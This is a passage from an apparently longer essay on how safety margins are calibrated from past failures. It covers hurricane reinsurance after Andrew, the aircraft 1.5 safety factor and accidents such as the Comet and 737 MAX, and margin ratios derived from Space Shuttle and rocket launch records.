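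After Andrew, reinsurers and then insurers adopted catastrophe models, which are programs that simulate thousands of years of storms. For each year, the program randomly draws the number of storms and the place and strength of each, then calculates the damage to the buildings an insurer covers. The loss exceeded in 1 percent of the simulated years is the insurer's "1-in-100-year" loss. GAO reports that insurers used these estimates to decide how many policies to write in a dangerous area, and commonly tried to keep the loss from a chosen disaster within 10 to 20 percent of their capital.

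A model still needs an assumption about storms larger than any on record. Froot and O'Connell fitted two standard curves to insured losses from 1949 to 1994. Under one of them, the Pareto distribution, a Southeastern hurricane had almost a 10 percent chance of costing more than $15 billion. They found this somewhat high and chose a curve with a thinner tail. But their data contained 26 such hurricanes, so the Pareto curve implies an average of about 2.5 that large, with about a 28 percent chance of one or none. If Andrew was the only one, 46 years of losses could not rule out the Pareto curve.

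Insurers also passed more of the risk to their customers. Florida homeowners had typically paid the first $500 of wind damage. The legislature then allowed hurricane deductibles of 2 to 5 percent of the amount insured, so the owner of a house insured for $250,000 would pay at least the first $5,000. Many companies left the state. National insurers sold 94 percent of Florida's homeowners' insurance in 1992 and less than 20 percent by 2012, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012).

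High prices attracted money, much of it to Bermuda, where taxes were low. *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (1997) reports that Bermuda's share of catastrophe reinsurance rose from under 1 percent to 25 percent in five years. GAO mentions analysts who doubted that all of the money was new to the industry, since existing insurers may have supplied some of it.

Florida set up a reinsurance fund and required every home insurer in the state to take part. At the time of GAO's report, the fund paid an insurer once its losses passed its share of $4.5 billion, and the fund's payments stopped at $15 billion. It charged less than private reinsurers, partly because it can borrow or impose a levy on Florida's insurers after a storm, whereas a private reinsurer must collect its loading beforehand.

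In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to examine the models that insurers use to justify their rates. The commission's *About the FCHLPM* says lawmakers wanted rates that were "neither excessive nor inadequate". The law required the commission to revise its standards at least once a year, and its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) shows that it now does so every odd-numbered year. Florida therefore has a body whose job is to correct the estimates whether or not a hurricane has struck, which NASA's cost reserves seem to have lacked.

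### The seasons of 2004 and 2005

Four hurricanes hit Florida within six weeks in 2004 and cost insurers over $20 billion there, but only one Florida insurer failed. GAO partly credits stricter underwriting and stronger building codes. It cites a 2002 study which found that Andrew would have done $8.1 billion less damage to homes if they had all met the later code.

In 2004, though, protection designed for one enormous hurricane did less against four moderate ones. Reinsurance contracts generally covered single storms. Citizens, Florida's insurer of last resort, received nothing from the state fund for that year's hurricanes, probably because the fund's threshold applied to each storm separately. Clark had told insurers in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (November 1992) to be ready to pay billions several years in a row, and had warned them against treating Andrew as a freak event.

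After Katrina and the rest of the 2005 hurricane season, modelling firms raised their estimates of expected hurricane losses by 20 to 100 percent, and insurers and reinsurers changed their prices to match, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Statement for the Record*. If the largest increase was right, some premiums had been based on half the true expected loss 13 years after Andrew, when the models were in general use.

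But it is not clear that the correction was right. RMS, another modelling firm, released a version of its model that assumed more hurricanes over the following five years, because storms had been more frequent since 1995. Florida's commission required an average going back to 1900. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Hurricane Model Re-Certified* (2007) reports that RMS withdrew the new version and won approval for one based on the long average. No hurricane made landfall in Florida for the next ten years, which Clark calls unprecedented in the historical record. Such a decade is possible at any underlying rate, so it does not prove the commission right, but it is a reason to doubt that an estimate revised after a disaster must be better than the one it replaced.

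By 2016 Clark was arguing that the models had made insurers as complacent as the old formulas had. She pointed to Texas, where most models put the 1-in-100-year loss at about $40 billion. That figure takes in all possible storms along the whole coast, much of which is sparsely populated. A storm of 1-in-100-year strength that came ashore near Galveston or Houston could cost more than $150 billion. Clark by then ran a company that sold an alternative method, so she stood to gain from the criticism, though she had also stood to gain in 1992, when she was right.

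### Learning, or a shortage of capital

Insured catastrophe losses in the United States came to $38.6 billion in 1992–94, in 1994 dollars, more than in the previous 43 years combined. The price of catastrophe reinsurance more than doubled and then began to fall. Froot and O'Connell measured price as premium divided by expected loss and found that it was five to seven times its historical average in 1993. In the 1970s and early 1980s, reinsurers had sometimes sold cover for less than the expected loss.

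On the failure feedback account, the price rise after Andrew looks like a correction. Reinsurers learned that they had charged too little, so they charged more. Froot and O'Connell proposed a competing explanation, that large claims had used up reinsurers' capital and the survivors could charge more for what remained. To test the two explanations, they examined 489 contracts that 37 insurers had bought through the broker Guy Carpenter between 1970 and 1994. Reinsurers should learn very little about Californian earthquakes from a hurricane, so if learning raises prices, it should do so mostly on contracts that cover the kind of disaster that has just happened. A shortage of capital should raise prices on all contracts, because the same money backs them all.

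Reinsurance prices rose on nearly all contracts. Froot and O'Connell estimated that a $10 billion catastrophe raised the average price by 19 to 40 percent over the following year, depending on how they measured each contract's risks, and cut the amount of reinsurance bought by 5 to 16 percent. In the 19 percent estimate, an insurer with the whole market in the stricken region paid only about 4 percent more than one with no business there. After Andrew, prices rose most on the contracts with the least hurricane risk. Froot and O'Connell found limited evidence of learning and concluded that scarce capital accounted for most of the changes.

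Jeremy Stein, an economist who commented on the chapter, found it convincing but saw a bias in the method. Nobody could observe exactly how much hurricane risk each contract carried, and errors in estimating it would make learning look weaker than it was. He also asked why capital should stay scarce, since reinsurers could avoid the expense of raising money after a disaster by building up a very large stock of capital beforehand. He suggested that they don't because the interest on that capital is taxed twice and because shareholders fear that managers will spend it badly. Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, adds the bargaining power of established reinsurers as a cause.

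Another objection is that reinsurers could learn something about earthquakes from a hurricane. Andrew discredited the method of judging catastrophes from premiums and state totals, as well as the hurricane estimates it had produced. A reinsurer that had used this method for all its catastrophes had reason, in September 1992, to doubt its earthquake estimates too. Such a general loss of confidence would raise prices on every contract, as a shortage of capital does, and it is the kind of lesson that a margin for unknown hazards most needs. However, it does not explain why prices rose most on the contracts with the least hurricane risk. Prices also began to fall within a couple of years, even though the Northridge earthquake caused another very large loss in 1994. That fits a shortage of capital, which ends when investors supply more, better than doubts about a method, which should last until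 someone has tested a better one.

To the extent that scarce capital explains the jump, a higher loading after a disaster is not evidence of better calibration to the risk. The reinsurer charges more because it has lost capital, and its prices will fall as it rebuilds that capital, even if its estimate of the risk never changes.

### Prices up to 2026

According to *Rückversicherer versuchen Preisverfall zu begrenzen*, a cash.ch report from the reinsurance industry's annual meeting in Monte Carlo, prices hit a long-term low in 2017, crept up, jumped in 2023, started to fall in 2025 and fell faster in 2026. The rating agency AM Best notes that worldwide insured catastrophe losses exceeded $100 billion in 2025 for the sixth year in a row, but that property reinsurance rates dropped by 10 to 20 percent on 1 January 2026. Reinsurers had made large profits, and the industry's capital had reached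 a record $790 billion by the end of March.

After the July 2026 renewals, Guy Carpenter's index of property catastrophe prices was down 16 percent, worldwide and in the United States (Willard 2026, *Global and US property cat rates down 16%, APAC 19%*). The broker adjusts its figures for changes in risk, so most of the fall must have been in the loading. Buyers surveyed by the rating agency Moody's thought prices would most likely fall another 7.5 to 15 percent in 2027 (Evans 2026, *Property reinsurance prices most likely to fall 7.5% to 15% in 2027*). By November, reinsurers were facing cuts of 10 percent or more at the January renewals (Green 2026, *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*). A 10 percent cut on top of the 16 percent would leave prices about a quarter below their 2025 level.

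All this fits the capital explanation well, but there is also some evidence of learning from losses. The largest price reductions in January 2026 went to buyers who had not made claims. Sabah's *Avrupa’da reasürans fiyatlarında çift haneli düşüş* reports that an executive at the French reinsurer SCOR said in November that prices were still rising for marine, energy and war risks, where recent losses had been heavy. Abundant capital lowers prices overall, but claims still affect which contracts cost more than others. The lower prices may still be adequate. In the summer of 2026 they were still high by long-term standards, and insured catastrophe losses in the first half of the year were $42 billion, 16 percent below the ten-year average, according to Journal de l'économie's *42 milliards de sinistres en moins, les prix chutent*.

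### Why insurers can learn from hurricanes at all

Hurricane insurance meets the conditions for failure feedback better than long-span bridges do. Losses recur. The data behind Froot and O'Connell's study list more than 1,100 American catastrophes since 1949, 107 of which cost over $100 million. Losses are measured in dollars, so an insurer can compare them directly with its estimates, and the cause is usually easy to find.

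Reinsurers can learn the risk of disaster faster by pooling records from many regions. By the 3/n rule for clean records, a reinsurer with a single region would need 150 quiet years to rule out a 2 percent annual chance of disaster. With 20 regions that have similar risks and do not suffer disasters together, it would need fewer than eight years. The real gain is smaller, because more houses are built on the coasts in the meantime and a storm sometimes strikes several regions. Insurers now working out what to charge for AI have no comparable record to pool.

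The industry also survived Andrew. American property insurers had about $195 billion of capital in 1990, adjusted for inflation, and the storm cost roughly a tenth of that. When an insurer fails, state guaranty associations generally pay its customers and bill the healthy companies. But GAO cautions that the industry's total capital overstates its strength, because only the companies with customers in the storm's path have to pay. Clark expects a direct hit on Miami by a storm like Andrew to cost more than $200 billion, and no American hurricane has yet tested whether insurers could absorb a loss that large.

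## Jetliners: a fixed safety factor and a long service record

Hurricane insurers change their prices every few years, but aircraft designers have used the same safety factor since the 1930s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, requires an airliner's structure to survive 1.5 times the limit load, the largest load that engineers expect on any aircraft of that type. Airliners have become extremely safe over that time. The history of the 1.5 factor suggests that repeated crashes did not produce it. If they had, it would be the best example of failure feedback.

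### Where the 1.5 came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building a machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s American authorities gave each aircraft a load factor, the multiple of its own weight that it had to carry without breaking. For a typical civil aeroplane this was about 6, or 6 g. *Factor of Safety*, a US Air Force history (Muller and Schmid, 1978), explains that engineers assumed a safety factor of 2, which implied that pilots would not normally exceed 3 g, although no rule stopped them from doing so.

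Flight tests soon showed that pilots flew closer to the limit. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in an Army fighter designed for 8.5 g, so his actual safety factor was about 1.09. The Army raised the design load for fighters to 12 g after engineers learned from instrument readings, rather than from wing failures, how easily pilots could reach the old limit.

In 1930 engineers measured the loads on the tail of another fighter and found that they were two-thirds of the loads it was designed for. Two reports drew opposite conclusions from the same data. If the measured load is 100 and the design load is 150, an engineer who believes in a safety factor of 2 will say that the design load should be 200, while one who believes in 1.5 will say that 150 is exactly right. Muller and Schmid point out that nobody had the statistics to justify either factor.

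The Army Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for aircraft generally in March 1934, the same year civil regulators made it their minimum. A. Epstein, who wrote structural requirements for the Air Corps, later recalled that aircraft were flying at two-thirds or more of their design load without damage, so a lower factor seemed natural. F. R. Shanley, who worked for the civil regulator, wanted to keep the permitted loads high. A pilot whose aeroplane breaks at 12 g may fly up to 6 g under a factor of 2, but up to 8 g under a factor of 1.5. The change therefore brought the official factor into line with how pilots already flew, without making existing aeroplanes any weaker.

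Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, reject some engineers' explanation that 1.5 comes from the ratio of the stress that breaks aluminium to the stress that permanently bends it. The Air Corps chose 1.5 for tails before it began using the alloy with that ratio, and an earlier alloy's ratio was about 1.7.

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a NASA paper by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, reports that the 1.5 safety factor has no single origin, and that engineers had noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were already flying safely. The factor was calibrated to aircraft that had survived. Their record can show that 1.5 is not far too small, but not whether 1.4 would have done as well.

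Theodore Cooper reasoned from past success in much the same way before the Quebec Bridge fell. The aircraft engineers had better evidence because they had measured loads in flight. They also combined the safety factor with a flight envelope, the limits on speed and load that pilots must respect, so that later flights would resemble past successful ones.

### What the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues say the factor covers accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending such loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed. It does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in the strength of materials, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes. They regard it as luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft from one of these.

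Engineers have not always justified the factor this way. In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Army's aircraft engineering centre, considered reducing it. Its defenders replied that it allowed for fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in thickness, and might also help an aircraft hit by shellfire. Only thickness appears on both lists. The factor stayed the same even though its justification changed, as one would expect if engineers were keeping it by convention.

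The factor may also have stayed at 1.5 because lowering it would save little weight. Using a formula based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, Modlin and Zipay estimate that a factor of 1.4 would cut an aircraft's structural weight by 4 percent, and 1.25 by about 10.5 percent. By the same formula, going back to 2 would add about 19 percent.

A fixed factor also works better when engineers know the load it multiplies. Larsen and Raju explain in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* that engineers can define an airliner's largest load very well, because airliners usually have a design life of about 75,000 flights and a manufacturer may build thousands of copies. Spacecraft engineers know much less about their loads and generally multiply their first estimates by an additional factor of at least 1.5. Measurements from service can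 therefore make an airliner safer by correcting the limit load, even if the factor stays the same.

Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up or crashed between 1963 and 1991 after loads exceeded the limit, most of them in storms. In 1966 a Boeing 707 hit a gust near Mount Fuji that far exceeded its design limit. The deadliest case was in 1991, when a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died.

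Other aircraft survived. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 fell 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, rolled over twice and landed with no deaths. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 dived 30,000 feet and pulled as much as 5 g. Large airliners normally have a limit of 2.5 g, which the safety factor of 1.5 raises to 3.75 g. The comparison is rough because the force on the wings also depends on the aircraft's weight at the time, but the 747 seems to have been stronger than its safety factor required.

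These cases show what the factor is for, but not whether 1.5 is the right size. To judge that, an engineer would need to know how quickly loads become rarer as they grow. Suppose they become ten times rarer for each additional 20 percent of the limit load. Loads above 1.5 times the limit would then be about 300 times rarer than loads above the limit, and loads above 1.4 times would be 100 times rarer. Cutting the factor to 1.4 would save 4 percent of the structural weight but roughly triple the number of break-ups. A different assumption would give a different answer, and in 1934 nobody had enough measurements to know which assumption was right.

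### The Comet and the test that hid the fatigue

The British manufacturer de Havilland built an unusually large safety margin into the cabin of its Comet, which in May 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. To fly economically, a jet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold in about 50 percent more pressure than usual.

British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company and the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's technical requirements, believed that a cabin with enough margin against bursting to pass this test would also be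 safe from fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads.

In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and the Indian inquiry blamed the storm. In January 1954 another broke up near Elba, killing 35. The airline withdrew its Comets while de Havilland modified everything it imagined could have caused the disaster. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the suspected causes included fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

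Investigators then put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pumped it up to flight pressure. It split at the corner of a squarish window after 3,060 real and simulated flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Yet de Havilland's own test fuselage had lasted 16,000 flights, more than the planned life of 10,000.

The FAA attributes the difference to De Havilland's use of the same fuselage for its pressure and fatigue tests. The pressure test showed a large safety margin, but pumping the fuselage up to twice its working pressure also permanently changed the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in passenger service had gone through this, so the fatigue test failed to expose the hazard.

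The service record could not have revealed the problem much earlier. British Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by the time of the Naples crash. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect record of that length rules out only a failure rate above about 1 in 8,000 hours. The rule also assumes that every hour is equally dangerous, but fatigue makes an aircraft's thousandth flight riskier than its tenth.

From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. This corrected a specific mistake, but regulators had already begun to publish new fatigue requirements in 1953, before the Elba crash. Designers also moved away from "safe-life" design, which relies on calculating how long a part will last and replacing or repairing it by then. Boeing and others were already using "fail-safe" design, which gives loads a second path and stops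 cracks from spreading. Modern rules combine the two and require a damaged structure to remain safe between inspections.

The factor of 1.5 on flight loads did not change after the Comet crashes. A thicker cabin wall would have reduced the stress and delayed the cracks, but the Comet already exceeded the required margin by a quarter. Like the bridge collapses, the crashes did not show engineers what a better general safety factor would be.

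Fail-safe design did not end structural failures. Boeing divided the 737's skin into 10-inch panels with reinforcing straps, so that a crack would open one panel and release the pressure harmlessly. Engineers allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost 18 feet of its fuselage in flight after salt water and fatigue had weakened it. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

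In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by engineers reasonably believing something false. He thinks such accidents are more likely in highly innovative designs and, unlike freak coincidences, can recur until someone corrects the belief. The Aloha accident also shows that some faults in a design may appear only after decades in service, because old aircraft fail in ways that young ones don't.

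### How anyone can know that a jetliner is safe

The FAA requires each safety-critical system on a new airliner to run for an average of at least a billion hours between failures. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) starts from the puzzle that no practical test could demonstrate this figure. A single unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years without failing, and no manufacturer could run enough units in parallel to shorten the test sufficiently.

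In theory, engineers solve this with redundancy. Suppose one unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and a second identical unit can take over. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But failures often share a cause. For example, one flock of birds can damage two engines. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both units, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent.

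Tests have a similar weakness. The FAA has engineers fire dead birds into running engines, and experts still argue about whether the type, number and speed of the birds match real flight. Other scholars reply that engineers need only useful knowledge, and that most machines work most of the time. Downer accepts this for ordinary machines. But a claim about failures over a billion hours depends on events so rare that a small mismatch between the test and real flight can make it wrong.

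Even so, the airliners that passed these assessments have generally turned out to be about as reliable as predicted. Downer's explanation is that regulators do not really get their knowledge from the calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the changes will not make the new one worse, and assume that it will be about as reliable. He identifies three things that make this work:

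- Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for many hours, so rare failures show up.
- Manufacturers change the basic design slowly. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them.
- Investigators trace accidents and near-misses to their causes, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and engineers correct the design.

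The first two are enough to predict an aircraft's reliability, and the third improves it. This is a version of the failure feedback account, but the losses mostly change particular parts, tests and rules instead of a general margin. It also depends on engineers keeping the rest of the design the same, because a lesson about one pattern of rivets no longer helps once they stop using that pattern. Downer argues that nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to learn from in this way.

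### Concorde

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, shows what happens when designers depart from aircraft types with a long service record. Flying at more than twice the speed of other airliners required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and unusual landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they flew without a fatal accident from 1976 until July 2000, when one crashed on take-off from Paris.

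Concorde's safety record looked excellent for 24 years, but the aircraft made only about 50,000 flights in total. Even just before its one fatal crash, its clean record could have ruled out only crash rates above about 1 in 17,000 flights. After the crash, the observed rate was about 1 in 50,000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

One crash is too little evidence to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million flights. But Concorde still compares poorly with flights in general. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that a person taking a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, or a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. If Concorde had been that safe, the chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been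 about half a percent.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from Concorde's new and unusual design, because the aircraft also flew rarely, which gave engineers fewer chances to find its faults. The engine layout does give Downer some support. Concorde's engines sat together in shared housings, which regulations forbid on other airliners, and this contributed to the disaster. The authorities grounded the fleet for more than a year while engineers modified it. Concorde retired in 2003, so those lessons benefited only a small fleet for less than two years.

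### What counts as a small change

Downer's explanation depends on being able to tell a modest revision from a new design, and experts disagree about this. He cites research finding that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite airframes as radical, but he considers the move conservative because of military experience with composites. If an analyst can decide whether a change was small after seeing an aircraft's safety record, the theory can explain any outcome, because any unsafe aircraft can be said to have departed from a stable design.

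The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case. The 737 dates from the 1960s and has one of the longest service records of any airliner, yet two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had added MCAS, software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Faulty data from a single sensor reportedly activated it 24 times in the first crash.

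People disagreed about the cause of the 737 MAX crashes. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) quotes the US congressman Sam Graves as saying that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Others blamed MCAS and Boeing's design process. The Transportation Department's inspector general found weaknesses in the FAA's certification guidance. IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* blames design shortcuts meant to make a new aircraft seem like an old one.

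The crashes support Downer in one respect. Millions of earlier flights were evidence about the features Boeing had kept, but not about MCAS. It might be better to judge the size of a design change by whether it adds a new way for the aircraft to crash, even if it alters little else. By that standard MCAS was a large change, and engineers could have recognized this before the aircraft flew.

But the MAX crashes also expose a problem with relying on stable designs. If regulators ask fewer questions about a modified aircraft than about a new one, a manufacturer has a reason to call its aircraft modified. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, accepts that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification". He therefore thinks that aviation safety also depended on managers who were willing to give up profitable innovations without being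 able to prove with numbers that they were right. He blames the crashes on avoidable design faults and a decline in Boeing's engineering culture, not on the limits of testing.

This is plausible, since engineers did not need a billion hours of flight to discover the danger of relying on one sensor. It also makes the theory harder to test, because outsiders can count flights but cannot easily measure a company's culture. A fair test would have experts rate, before each new airliner enters service, how much it differs from its predecessors, and would then compare those ratings with the airliners' accident records.

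In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The plug appeared to be missing crucial bolts, and inspectors reportedly found badly bolted plugs on other aircraft. Zipay and colleagues count missing parts among the errors that the factor of 1.5 is not meant to cover.

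## Rockets and the Space Shuttle: measuring how much risk analysts missed

Aircraft engineers kept a safety factor that seemed to work, but nobody measured how much of it unforeseen hazards used up. Space engineers have tried to measure this. In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues compared the risk that analysts could have calculated for a rocket with the risk that its flights later revealed, and used the gap to suggest a margin for machines that have not flown yet. If the method works, engineers can set a margin for a new machine from the losses of older ones, without waiting for new losses.

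### Adding up the ways to fail

Engineers usually calculate the chance of disaster in a complex machine with probabilistic risk assessment. The NASA presentation *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process* reduces it to asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in disaster, estimate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities.

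Suppose fuel leaks on 1 flight in 100, a leak catches fire 1 time in 10, and a fire destroys the vehicle half the time. That sequence destroys the vehicle on 1 flight in 2,000. If the other sequences on the analysts' list add up to 1 in 400, the total is 0.3 percent, or about 1 in 333. Now suppose the analysts overlooked a weak seal that destroys the vehicle on 1 flight in 100. The true risk is 1.3 percent, or about 1 in 77, and the margin ratio (the omitted risk divided by the calculated risk) is about 3.3. The calculation can't reveal the omission, because a sequence missing from the list counts as zero.

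According to Benjamin and colleagues, the method works well for failures that spread along the connections engineers designed, such as a broken pump starving an engine, but poorly when parts affect each other in unintended ways, such as a leaking booster burning through a neighbouring fuel tank.

### Estimates for the Shuttle

During the Apollo programme, NASA stopped calculating the probability that its missions would succeed. General Electric had put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely below 5 percent. NASA's head thought the number could do "irreparable harm" if it became public, and he ended the work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). Apollo then landed crews on six of its seven attempts. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), the NASA engineer Harry Jones argues that this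 success made risk analysis look unreasonably pessimistic, and that NASA went on to design the Shuttle without it.

Analysts still produced estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on one flight, and Benjamin and colleagues collected them:

| Year | Estimate | How analysts made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
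| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but without combining the Shuttle's main elements |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full assessments after the Columbia accident |

The sponsors of the 1982 study chose its low figures. Its author had noted that other solid-fuel rockets failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract objected that some of those motors were 10 to 20 years old, and decided to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. The Shuttle had two boosters, so the historical rates would have put the risk from the boosters alone between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 17.

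Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, also preferred flight records to judgement. His *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* cites a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

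Feynman also made an allowance for undiscovered hazards in the Shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant a risk of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from known problems that engineers had not yet solved. NASA's management put the engine's total risk at 1 in 100,000.

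### Taking the accidents back out

By 2011 NASA had 30 years of flights and a detailed model of the Shuttle's risks. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used that model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been, given the design at the time. It put the risk at about 1 in 12 for the first flight, about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to the loss of Challenger on the 25th, and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

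Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much of that early danger a good analyst could have calculated without the two accidents. They changed only two entries in Hamlin's list of ways to lose the crew, catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor and debris striking the Shuttle during ascent. For both, they used the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned after NASA had made its corrections. This reduces the estimated risk of losing the crew on the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42.

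The same procedure gives a second, lower curve for the whole programme. The hindsight risk was about 5 times the value on that curve just before the 25th flight and about 3 times before the 87th. Subtracting the calculated part gives margin ratios of 4 and 2.

The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35, made before any Shuttle accident, was within a factor of three of the hindsight figure. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager, was therefore too generous when he said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time", as quoted in a Florida Today report reposted by Pearlman (2011), *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*.

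The hindsight figures come from a model, and they imply more lost crews than NASA actually had. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the expected number of losses in 25 flights is 2.5. NASA had one, and the chance of one or none would be about 27 percent, so the difference could easily be luck. But Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a curve to the Shuttle's early risk, and extending it over all 135 flights implies about 6.5 losses. NASA had two, and if the curve were right, the chance of two or fewer would be only about 4 percent. Either NASA was lucky or the model exaggerates the Shuttle's danger, in which case the factor of 5 may also be too high.

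### Early launches of other rockets

The Shuttle had only two accidents, so Benjamin and colleagues also looked at uncrewed rockets, which fail far more often. They counted launches of 19 rocket families between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of these had flown at least five times, and 28 percent of each family's first five launches, taken together, failed (21 of 75). The failure rate over all 3,665 launches was 6.8 percent, about a quarter as high.

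The improvement did not start straight away. Four of the 15 rocket families failed on their first launch (27 percent), and 17 of their 60 second to fifth launches failed (28 percent). The samples are small, but they show no sign that a successful first launch, or the lessons of a failed one, made the next few launches safer.

Over longer periods the failure rate fell steadily. For the Soviet Soyuz family, the American Atlas and Delta, and the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves of the form

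risk on flight *x* = starting risk × e^(−0.018*x*).

At this rate, the risk halves about every 39 flights (ln 2 / 0.018), and about a tenth of it remains after 125. The starting risks ranged from 13 percent for the Shuttle to 72 percent for Soyuz, but the same rate of decline fitted all four. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to every programme's policy of removing the causes that failures revealed. If they are right, this rate is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the speed of failure feedback.

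Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than along the smooth curve. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, whereas the curve implies a fall of about a third. It dropped by about 40 percent with the redesign after Challenger and by about 35 percent after Columbia. It rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive, because more debris then struck the Shuttle. On Hamlin's account, NASA made large improvements only after accidents had shown what was driving the risk.

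The decline also disappears across the industry as a whole. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 795 American orbital flights from 1980 to 2015 and found 52 with launch vehicle errors, including some that left a payload in the wrong orbit or damaged it. About half of the errors came from mistakes in manufacturing, assembly, software and similar processes, and a third from design. Both kinds occurred at a fairly constant rate throughout the period. Go and colleagues think this is probably because companies kept updating their rockets until they were in effect different machines. Airliners, by contrast, became safe while manufacturers changed the basic design slowly.

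### The recommended margins

Benjamin and colleagues combined these records into guidelines for systems that have not yet operated. In the table below, a "novel design" uses significantly new technology, combines existing technology in a new way, goes beyond the scale its builders understand, or connects its parts so tightly that trouble in one quickly affects another.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Record behind it |
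|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other cycles of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system without a novel design; mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Novel design; at least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights |
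| About 2 | Novel design; significant time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had already had the post-Columbia improvements |
| About 4 | Novel design; significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, with looser support from reactors and human error |
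| Up to 9 | New technology or scale well beyond experience; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management | Soyuz family, first 75 flights |

To use the table, an agency first decides the highest total risk it will accept. Since

total risk = calculated risk × (1 + margin ratio),

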